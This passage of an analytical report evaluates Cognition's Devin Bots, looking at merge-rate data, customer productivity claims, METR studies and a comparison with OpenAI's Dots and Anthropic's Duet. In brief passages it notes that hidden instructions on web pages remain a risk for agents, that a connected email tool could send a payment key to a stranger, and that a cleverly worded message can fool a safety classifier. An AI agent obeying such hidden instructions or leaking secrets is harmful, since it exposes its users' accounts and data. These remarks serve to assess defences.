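Devin's record before Bots is much longer, and its early results were poor. Answer.AI, a research company that regularly tests AI developer tools, spent a month with Devin and published its results in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on 3. It moved data from Notion into Google Sheets in about an hour, with only a few minutes of help. But when the testers asked it to put several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that didn't support this, Devin spent more than a day on the problem and invented features that didn't exist. The team couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, even when it had completed similar ones.

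Answer.AI's results are out of date because the models behind Devin have changed completely since the trial. The 20 tasks, chosen by one team, were also too few to give a precise success rate. The trial is still a useful example for reports about Bots to follow, because Answer.AI listed every task, including the failures.

In a late 2025 performance review of Devin, Cognition reported that people merged 67 percent of its pull requests, up from 34 percent a year earlier. That works out to about one and a half attempts for each merged change, down from about three. Cognition attributes part of the improvement to a better understanding of large codebases. Customers had probably also learned what to ask for, and giving Devin fewer of the tasks it usually fails would raise its merge rate even if Devin stayed the same.

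Data from 2026 shows a similar merge rate. Amplifying.ai, a site that tracks the public output of coding agents, counted 83,590 pull requests from Devin on GitHub between August 24 and October 18. People or automatic rules merged 58,822 of them, or 70.4 percent. This is the best baseline for Bots because it comes from outside Cognition, covers a large number of pull requests and ends a month before the launch. The count leaves out private repositories, where most of Devin's corporate customers presumably work, so the small rise from 67 percent may reflect different users rather than improvements to Devin.

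A merge also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. Of the merged pull requests, 13.1 percent had any review on record, and some of those reviews came from bots. In a sample of 120 merged in August or the last days of July, half had merged within 23 minutes. The median was about 20 minutes for pull requests without a human review and 1 hour 49 minutes for those with one. Many of those without a human review probably came from people working alone, who may have read the code without leaving a review. In repositories that belong to companies or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), a person had reviewed 51.6 percent of merged pull requests.

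Amplifying.ai found that 45.8 percent of the merged pull requests it sampled touched a test file. Some changes, such as documentation corrections, don't need a test. But if a Bot's changes merge without a reviewer or a new test, a high merge rate mostly shows that nobody objected to them.

For comparison with Monster Walk, the same data shows that Devin opened about 10,400 public pull requests a week in those two months. One person opening 1,900 would equal 18 percent of that weekly total.

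### Customer stories and the rest of an engineer's job

Cognition's performance review also reports some very large time savings. One organisation's developers took an average of 30 minutes to fix a security vulnerability, while Devin took a minute and a half. At a bank converting hundreds of thousands of files from an old data-processing system, Devin finished each file in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for an engineer. Cognition calls the security results standout examples, so they can't be taken as typical. This kind of work should also suit agents best, because it has many similar pieces and a clear way to check each one.

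Even a large time saving on one task can have little effect on an engineer's overall productivity. In the same review, Cognition wrote that engineers spend only 20 percent of their time coding. By Amdahl's law, an agent that did all the coding instantly would make an engineer only 1.25 times as productive. Cognition's December announcement quotes an engineer at Mercor, a hiring company, who considers "10 to 15 times" a lower bound on the gain from Devin. To achieve that gain across the whole job, Devin would have to take over at least 90 percent of the work, including most of the planning, reviewing and talking to people.

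Bots are Cognition's attempt to handle that other 80 percent. The review, written about a year before they launched, describes Devin as senior at understanding code but junior at carrying out work, and best at clear tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Devin couldn't handle an ambiguous project from end to end and usually did worse when someone added requirements partway through. Cognition also wrote that Devin "cannot manage reports or stakeholders", which is roughly what a Bot is meant to do. Models have improved a lot since, so the criticism may no longer hold. But the pre-Bot productivity figures come from work that people had scoped and assigned, so they aren't evidence that a Bot scopes work well.

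Results also vary widely between companies. *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 334 product and engineering leaders from the second quarter of 2026. AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organisations, but productivity fell in 30 percent of all organisations surveyed. McKinsey now sells Devin with Cognition, along with advice on how to use it, so it benefits if companies believe that good results require help. Leaders' estimates of productivity are also rough. Even so, the survey is a good reason to be careful with stories from a few satisfied customers.

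### Citigroup's smaller vendor bill

Citigroup is the most impressive of those customers. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on an earnings call in October that 14,000 of its engineers use Devin and that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30 percent in a year. Executives have to be careful about what they tell investors, so both figures are more trustworthy than a testimonial on a product page.

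It is unclear how much of the fall Devin caused. In the remarks that Shao quotes, Fraser said that spending fell because Citi brought work in-house, and that Devin had made in-house development more efficient. In its December announcement, Cognition shortened this to Devin "driving 30% savings". But Citi had other reasons to bring work in-house. In March 2025, four months before Citi started using Devin, Reuters reported that the bank planned to cut outside contractors from half of its technology workforce to a fifth, partly to improve its controls.

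Devin isn't Citi's only AI tool for programmers. Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform* reports that the bank gave AI tools to 30,000 developers, which freed up about 100,000 hours a week. That is 3.3 hours per developer, or about 8 percent of a 40-hour week. This is a solid gain and probably more realistic for a large company than a tenfold one. Citi could also have negotiated lower prices or finished some large projects.

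Citi's saving can also be smaller than the drop in its vendor bill. If Citi used to pay vendors $100 for some work and now pays $70, but spends another $20 on its own engineers and Devin, it has saved $10. Cognition puts Citi's return on its spending at "more than 20x". If half of the benefit would have happened without Devin, the return is half that.

Wu's estimates for customers in general are lower. EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that customers' analyses mostly put the return at 6 to 15 times, with an average of about 12, and that nobody has audited these figures. The $1.5 billion in the title is Wu's forecast, not a saving that Citi has reported. The article also reports that products built with Devin launched 30 to 40 percent faster than earlier ones. Launch speed is closer to a measure of productivity, although Citi may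 have given Devin the simpler products.

### What outside measurements add

People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

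The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about Devin today. The gap between engineers' perceived and measured productivity is more likely to have lasted. Engineers who say they feel ten times as productive do feel that way, but the feeling can come from watching a lot of code appear.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now seemed to finish about 18 percent sooner with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent sooner, but the margin of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the estimates were probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR decided to change the design of the experiment.

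METR's other well-known measurement is the length of task an agent can do alone. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. By early 2026 the estimate for the strongest model had passed ten hours, though with a very wide margin of error because METR had few tasks that long. This supports Cognition's view that agents can handle much larger pieces of work than they could in 2024. It doesn't directly show that a Bot can do weeks of work, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and scored automatically, and a 50% success rate would leave a manager with a lot of checking to do.

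Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind found AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. This finding is more credible because DeepMind sells AI models and had good commercial reasons to report a more impressive result.

If the same share applied to Monster Walk, about 1,670 of its 1,900 weekly pull requests would need some human input. At five minutes each, that would take 139 hours a week. DeepMind's code is probably harder and its standards higher, so the true share for a small game could be far lower. But anyone who claims a huge number of pull requests per person should explain how most of them were completed without steering. Cognition itself wrote in October, when it released FrontierCode 2.0, that agentic software engineering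 "remains far from solved."

### A trial that would measure Bots

A fair trial would compare a Bot with ordinary Devin, using the same models and budget. Comparing the Bot with engineers who have no AI would mix its effect with that of the underlying coding agent. It would also run into METR's problem that few developers still want to work without AI.

To test a Bot, researchers would need to assign whole areas of software, such as an Android app or a search service, because a Bot works toward a goal for weeks and learns over that time. They could pair similar areas and randomly choose which one in each pair gets the Bot. Swapping tools midway would be cheaper but wouldn't work well, since the second tool would be working on the first one's code. Some areas should have exact targets and others vague ones, because studies of agent teams found large gains on some kinds of task and losses on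 others.

Before the coin toss, each team would list what it wants done over the next 12 weeks, how much each item is worth to it and what would count as finished. Otherwise a Bot could raise its score by making lots of easy improvements that nobody had asked for. The score would leave out some useful work that wasn't on the list, so the researchers could report that separately.

The main result would be the value of accepted work per hour of people's time, which must include setting up the Bot, answering its questions, reading its code and fixing its mistakes. Engineers from outside the team would judge whether each item is finished, without knowing which tool produced it. Removing the session details from Devin's pull requests would help to hide this. After another eight weeks, the researchers would subtract any work that the team reverted or that caused a failure. They would also count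 every Bot that a team gave up on, because leaving those out would make the Bots that teams kept look typical.

The necessary size depends on how large the effect is. Suppose similar areas of software normally differ in output per hour by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the trial would need roughly this many areas with each tool, before allowing for any benefit from pairing:

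| True effect of a Bot on output per hour | Areas needed with each tool |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80 |
| 2 times | 10 |
| 4.5 times | 4 |

If Bots made people 4.5 times as productive, a five-month study covering eight areas of software would probably be enough to prove it, though a modest gain would be expensive to confirm. A company of Cognition's size could easily pay for the five-month study and let outside researchers publish the result, whatever it was.

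If more customers want a feature in Cognition's next early-access programme than it can admit at once, it could also draw lots for who gets it first and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison would take only a few weeks, so it would miss faults that take months to appear, but it would remove the suspicion that the first users were the keenest customers with the most suitable work.

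## How Devin Bots compare with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet

A trial against ordinary Devin would show what a Bot adds to Cognition's own product. But many customers are choosing between Bots and the persistent agents that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in the two months before Bots came out. Some already pay for a subscription that includes one of those agents.

### Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, at its annual developer event. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Each Dot has its own computer, uses the apps its owner connects, and keeps working between conversations.

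OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a Dot can do without a new request. A Dot can detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. If its owner bought a television a few weeks ago that now costs $300 less, the Dot can check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request.

Programming is one of many uses for a Dot. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a Dot can scope a change to an app, write the code and test it for the owner to review. Shao reports that Dots work with Codex to run teams of coding agents for larger jobs. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes a Dot as an endless chat with the model GPT-6 Astra. The Dot takes a request, starts separate chats in Codex or ChatGPT Work to carry it out, and reports back.

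A Bot and its child sessions work in much the same way. A Devin coordinator can read the full record of a child session, but it is unclear whether a Dot can read the full record of a Codex chat or only the final report. If it can read only the report, it would be less likely to catch a bad decision made during the chat.

DeveloperZine's *dotsの特徴は「委任可能な射程の長さ」* covers an OpenAI event in Tokyo where the main theme was how to keep agents working on long jobs. OpenAI's methods included Dots, a `/goal` command in Codex, and compaction, which condenses a long history so that an agent can continue. OpenAI's chief technology officer said the distinguishing feature of Dots is how much work people can delegate to them at a stretch.

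At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, could have a Dot on a personal account. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Dots need a lot of computing and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan in November, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers and to customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

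OpenAI credits more efficient models for the wider release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots began sending some tasks to cheaper OpenAI models in November. OpenAI says one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI measured this on its own test, LifeVal, which covers jobs like booking classes and ordering groceries, so the savings on coding tasks could be quite different.

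Owners decide what a Dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which owners use to set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. In the US, a Dot can also buy things if its owner approves the purchase. OpenAI says company administrators can manage who has access to Dots, which apps the Dots connect to and what the Dots' computers can do.

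Since December 2, a Dot has also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords, once its owner approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the model doesn't see the password when the Dot uses the password manager 1Password. But the Dot stays signed in until the website's session expires, so one approval can cover many later actions. Devin's saved browser profiles carry the same risk. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the danger but don't remove it.

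### Duet

Anthropic opened a research preview of Duet on October 21, 2026. At first, only US subscribers to Claude Pro or Max could join the waiting list, and Anthropic's release notes listed no wider release through November 12. Duet costs nothing extra but draws on the same usage limits as the rest of Claude. In March, Pro cost from $17 a month and Max cost $100 or $200 a month, according to VentureBeat.

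Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app for professionals and small business owners with too much to keep track of. Each morning, Duet sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. It monitors those apps during the day and messages the user only when something needs attention. Users can also give it larger jobs, such as sales forecasts, dashboards, prototypes and web apps.

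Shao reports that Duet can integrate with Claude Code. It is unclear how Duet divides work among Claude Code agents or whether it can follow a software project for weeks. Building a small web app for a shop owner is much easier than keeping two phone apps matched for a year.

Duet's controls suit an agent that reads email and writes messages. Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, and it checks with the user before acting on their behalf. The same classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) screens actions in both Duet and Claude Code, and another checks each Duet message for leaks of sensitive information.

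That last control could help with the gap in Devin's network limits, which don't stop a connected email tool from sending a payment key to a stranger. But a company with valuable secrets would want both the classifier and the network limits, because a cleverly worded message can fool a classifier but can't unblock an address.

Duet is a personal assistant, so the Anthropic product closest to a shared Bot may be Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Team and Enterprise plans in June. Colleagues delegate tasks to Claude by tagging it in Slack. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* describes an agent with memory across channels and limits that administrators set. An engineering team that uses only Anthropic's products would probably combine Claude Tag with Claude Code.

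### The three products side by side

| | Devin Bots | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing software projects | General assistant for home and work | General assistant for professionals and small businesses |
| Launch | November 17, 2026 | September 29, 2026; on the $20 plan since December 2 | October 21, 2026; preview with a waiting list |
| Coordination of coding agents | Divides a goal among Devin sessions and follows each until its pull request is ready to merge | Starts Codex chats and reports back; details of supervision unclear | Can integrate with Claude Code; details unclear |
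| Choice of models | Models from several labs and Cognition's own | OpenAI's models, with automatic routing | Designed around Claude Opus 5.5; other models unclear |
| Memory | The Bot's own notes, which Dreaming organises every night | Starts with the owner's ChatGPT memory and learns preferences | Unclear |
| Channels | Web app, Slack, text message, phone, group chat | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams, text message, calls | Phone app and claude.ai |
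| Approvals | People can approve merges, automations, tools and websites; settings can waive some of these | Owner approves sign-ins and purchases and sets rules for other actions | Checks with the user before acting for them; a classifier screens actions |
| Audit records | Log of sessions and permissions; coverage of Bots unclear | Exportable logs of Codex use; coverage of Dots unclear | Unclear |
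| Price | No separate price; customers presumably pay for Devin's usage | Included from $20 a month; Codex work counts towards limits | Included in Claude Pro and Max, within their limits |

The information about Dots' channels comes mainly from Le Fil IA's *Dots, Spaces, Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. OpenAI also plans to give Dots email addresses. It added audit logs of Codex use for enterprise customers in December 2025, nine months before Dots existed. Those logs might record that a Codex agent changed some code without recording that a Dot told it to.

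For a software team, the most important difference is probably who owns the agent. In a company's ChatGPT workspace, each member can create one personal Dot. If three engineers work on the fitness app, they may have three Dots with different memories, and only one may have a record that the product manager chose Google Pay. When that Dot's owner goes on holiday, the other engineers have to find out about the decision again. A shared Bot keeps the decision in one place, although team members can then give it conflicting instructions.

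OpenAI also offers organisations "specialist" Dots, so this difference could shrink quickly. A team that wants a shared agent should ask who owns its memory and who can correct it.

Price is a smaller difference than the $20 plan suggests, because Devin's cheapest paid plan also costs $20 and Claude Pro costs about the same. According to ClawBeat's summary, talking to a Dot didn't count towards a Pro subscriber's limits at launch, but the Codex chats it started did. A busy coding project therefore uses up the allowance much as a Bot's sessions use up Devin credits. A fair price comparison would use each product's cost per accepted change, which can't be worked out from subscription prices.

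*Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) is a hands-on review of OpenAI's new products from the day Dots launched, seven weeks before Bots came out. All three products have been available together only since November 17, and Anthropic still controls who gets into Duet. By December 5, nobody could have compared them on even a month-long project, the kind of work Cognition built Bots for. Benchmark scores for the underlying models can't replace such a comparison because they don't measure how the products differ in memory, supervision and asking people questions.

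### Were Bots among the first of their kind?

Shao calls Bots "some of the first" persistent agents designed specifically for software development. The restriction to software development matters because general persistent agents that could write code already existed. In April 2026, nearly seven months before Bots, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented shared agents that run on Codex. They keep working in the cloud while their users are away, on tasks such as writing code, preparing reports and answering messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* adds that they have persistent memory, can request approvals and work in Slack.

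GitHub Copilot, which is also built for programmers, already covers much of the same work. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026) presents it as a tool for planning, writing code, reviewing changes and investigating production problems, tasks that resemble several of Cognition's templates. GitHub's agents can also save notes. But if a developer has to start each job, the developer is still the manager, and Copilot is a set of tools for the manager to use. Copilot would be a manager too if one persistent Copilot agent held a goal and decided when to start the others.

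The same test applies to Cursor, a code editor whose agents have been able to work in the background since 2025. An agent that runs in the background may still forget everything when the job ends, so it isn't necessarily persistent. Codex may come closer, since it is built for software and has a command for pursuing a goal.

A smaller product, CodeCrew, had another part of the idea before November. CodeCrew's *Your coding agents, working as a crew on GitHub* describes giving each agent its own GitHub identity, so that one agent can write code and another, perhaps from a different company, can review it. CodeCrew merges a change only when the reviewer's identity has approved it. These agents have lasting identities, but a person or another program has to start every session.

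Shao's claim is reasonable if it means that few earlier products made only for software projects combined a lasting goal, memory, initiative and a team of coding agents. The words "some of" also allow for a rival having done so slightly earlier. But the claim is a poor reason to choose a Bot, because competitors already had most of the parts and could combine them within months.

### Will better models squeeze out products like Devin?

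Shao places Bots in a wider debate in Silicon Valley over companies that build products on other companies' models. Some people expect models to become so capable that, as Wu describes their view, "nothing else will matter at all." Wu disagrees and gives two main reasons.

One argument is that people need more ways to direct and inspect an agent as it takes on more work. Someone who gives a Bot a month of work may want to tell it what to optimise, how to use the project board and when to send updates, and to see a video of the finished feature. This seems right, because even a perfect programmer wouldn't know whether a customer who cancels late should get a refund until somebody decided.

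But this only shows that someone has to build such tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic can do that too. At the same event where it launched Dots, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Space, where people and Dots work on the same documents.

Wu's other reason is more specific to Cognition, which can use any lab's models. That might matter when a lab's models become unavailable. According to its release notes, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, and restored it on July 1. For those 19 days, customers who used only Anthropic's products had to use weaker Claude models, while a product with several suppliers could send its hardest work to another lab.

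Models also overtake each other quickly. Anthropic released five between September 1 and October 7, and it says one of them, Opus 5.5, matches the three-week-old Fable 5.1 on most work. A company that can switch whenever a better or cheaper model appears doesn't have to guess which lab will be ahead.

Switching may improve quality only slightly at the moment, since leading OpenAI and Anthropic models scored within three points of each other on both FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4. Cost may be the better reason to switch, since Cognition can mix models through Fusion and use its own SWE models for routine work.

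The argument about cost has some outside support from Todoist, which makes a to-do list app. *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) describes the company's in-house code reviewer, which now uses open models and routes work among models to save money. It does about 4,500 reviews a month for less than $2 each, or under $9,000 in total. Prasad estimates that this is about a tenth of the cost of comparable products from the leading labs.

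That example is also a problem for Cognition, because Todoist got the benefit of mixing models by building its own tool, starting with a simple script that sent each change to Google's Gemini. If companies can do this for code review, some will do it for coordination too. A full Bot is much harder to build than a reviewer, but coding agents make building one cheaper.

### The case for the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic supply Cognition with models and also compete with it, so they can undercut its prices. Suppose a coding task costs a lab $1 in computing, and the lab charges other companies $2 for it. If Cognition uses that lab's model, it has to charge more than $2 to make money. The lab could charge $1.50 in its own product and still earn 50 cents.

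Undercutting Cognition isn't obviously in the lab's interest, because the lab would have earned $1 by supplying the model. It gains from the lower price only if Cognition would otherwise have used a rival's model for the task, or if having the customer directly is worth more than 50 cents. Cognition's freedom to use any model protects it from dependence on a single supplier, but therefore also gives each supplier a reason to go after its customers.

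Labs can also develop a model and a product together. If Codex agents keep losing track of long projects, OpenAI can train its next model to address that weakness. Cognition can do this only with its own models and has to work around the faults in other companies' models. Some of these workarounds become useless when the models improve, as happened with early coding tools that split each edit between two models.

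CodeCrew makes a similar argument about a Bot's central function, calling the coordinator that runs coding agents "a commodity now". It says the valuable part is keeping the writer separate from the reviewer. CodeCrew sells that part, so it has an interest in saying this. But the success of Anthropic's thousand-agent proof does suggest that a strong model can coordinate a large team with fairly little human help, at least when an exact checker catches the errors.

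OpenAI can also get its agents to customers quickly. It has included Dots in a $20 subscription, and on November 18, the day after Bots launched, it turned them on by default for eligible enterprise customers, while Cognition has to persuade companies to buy another product. But bundling is expensive for OpenAI. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to reach a $20 billion funding target. If it has to raise prices or tighten limits, Cognition's cheaper mix of models will look more attractive.

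The sale of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, can support either view. SpaceX bought it in August in a deal that valued it at $60 billion, so a product that grew using other companies' models was very valuable. But SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, which suggests that it saw an advantage in owning both.

### What would settle the argument

A useful experiment would give the same projects and budget to a Dot working with Codex, a Bot restricted to the same OpenAI models, and a Bot free to use any model. Comparing the Dot with the restricted Bot would test whether Cognition's product improves results, and comparing the two Bots would test whether a free choice of models improves them further. Devin's customers can already get close to the restricted version by linking a ChatGPT subscription.

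Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improve, since the argument is about the future. Suppose the Dot finishes 50 of 100 projects this year and the restricted Bot finishes 60. If they finish 80 and 81 with next year's models, the labs' supporters have a strong case. If they finish 80 and 84, the gap has shrunk from ten projects to four, but the Bot still avoids a fifth of the Dot's failures. Researchers would then need harder projects to tell whether the product matters less or the test has become too easy.

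Business results would help too. Cognition's revenue run rate nearly tripled between May and December while Codex and Claude Code were also improving, so better models haven't displaced it yet. But revenue doesn't show how much Cognition pays the labs. Wu's case gets stronger if Cognition keeps a growing share of its revenue after paying for models, and weaker if it has to cut prices every time a lab improves its own agent.

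Companies that have both ChatGPT Enterprise and Devin may provide the clearest evidence. Many of them got Dots by default within a day of the launch of Bots. If their engineers are still giving new projects to Bots next autumn, even though their existing OpenAI contract covers Dots, Bots are probably worth their price. If Devin usage falls at these companies but not at companies without ChatGPT Enterprise, Dots are the likely reason.
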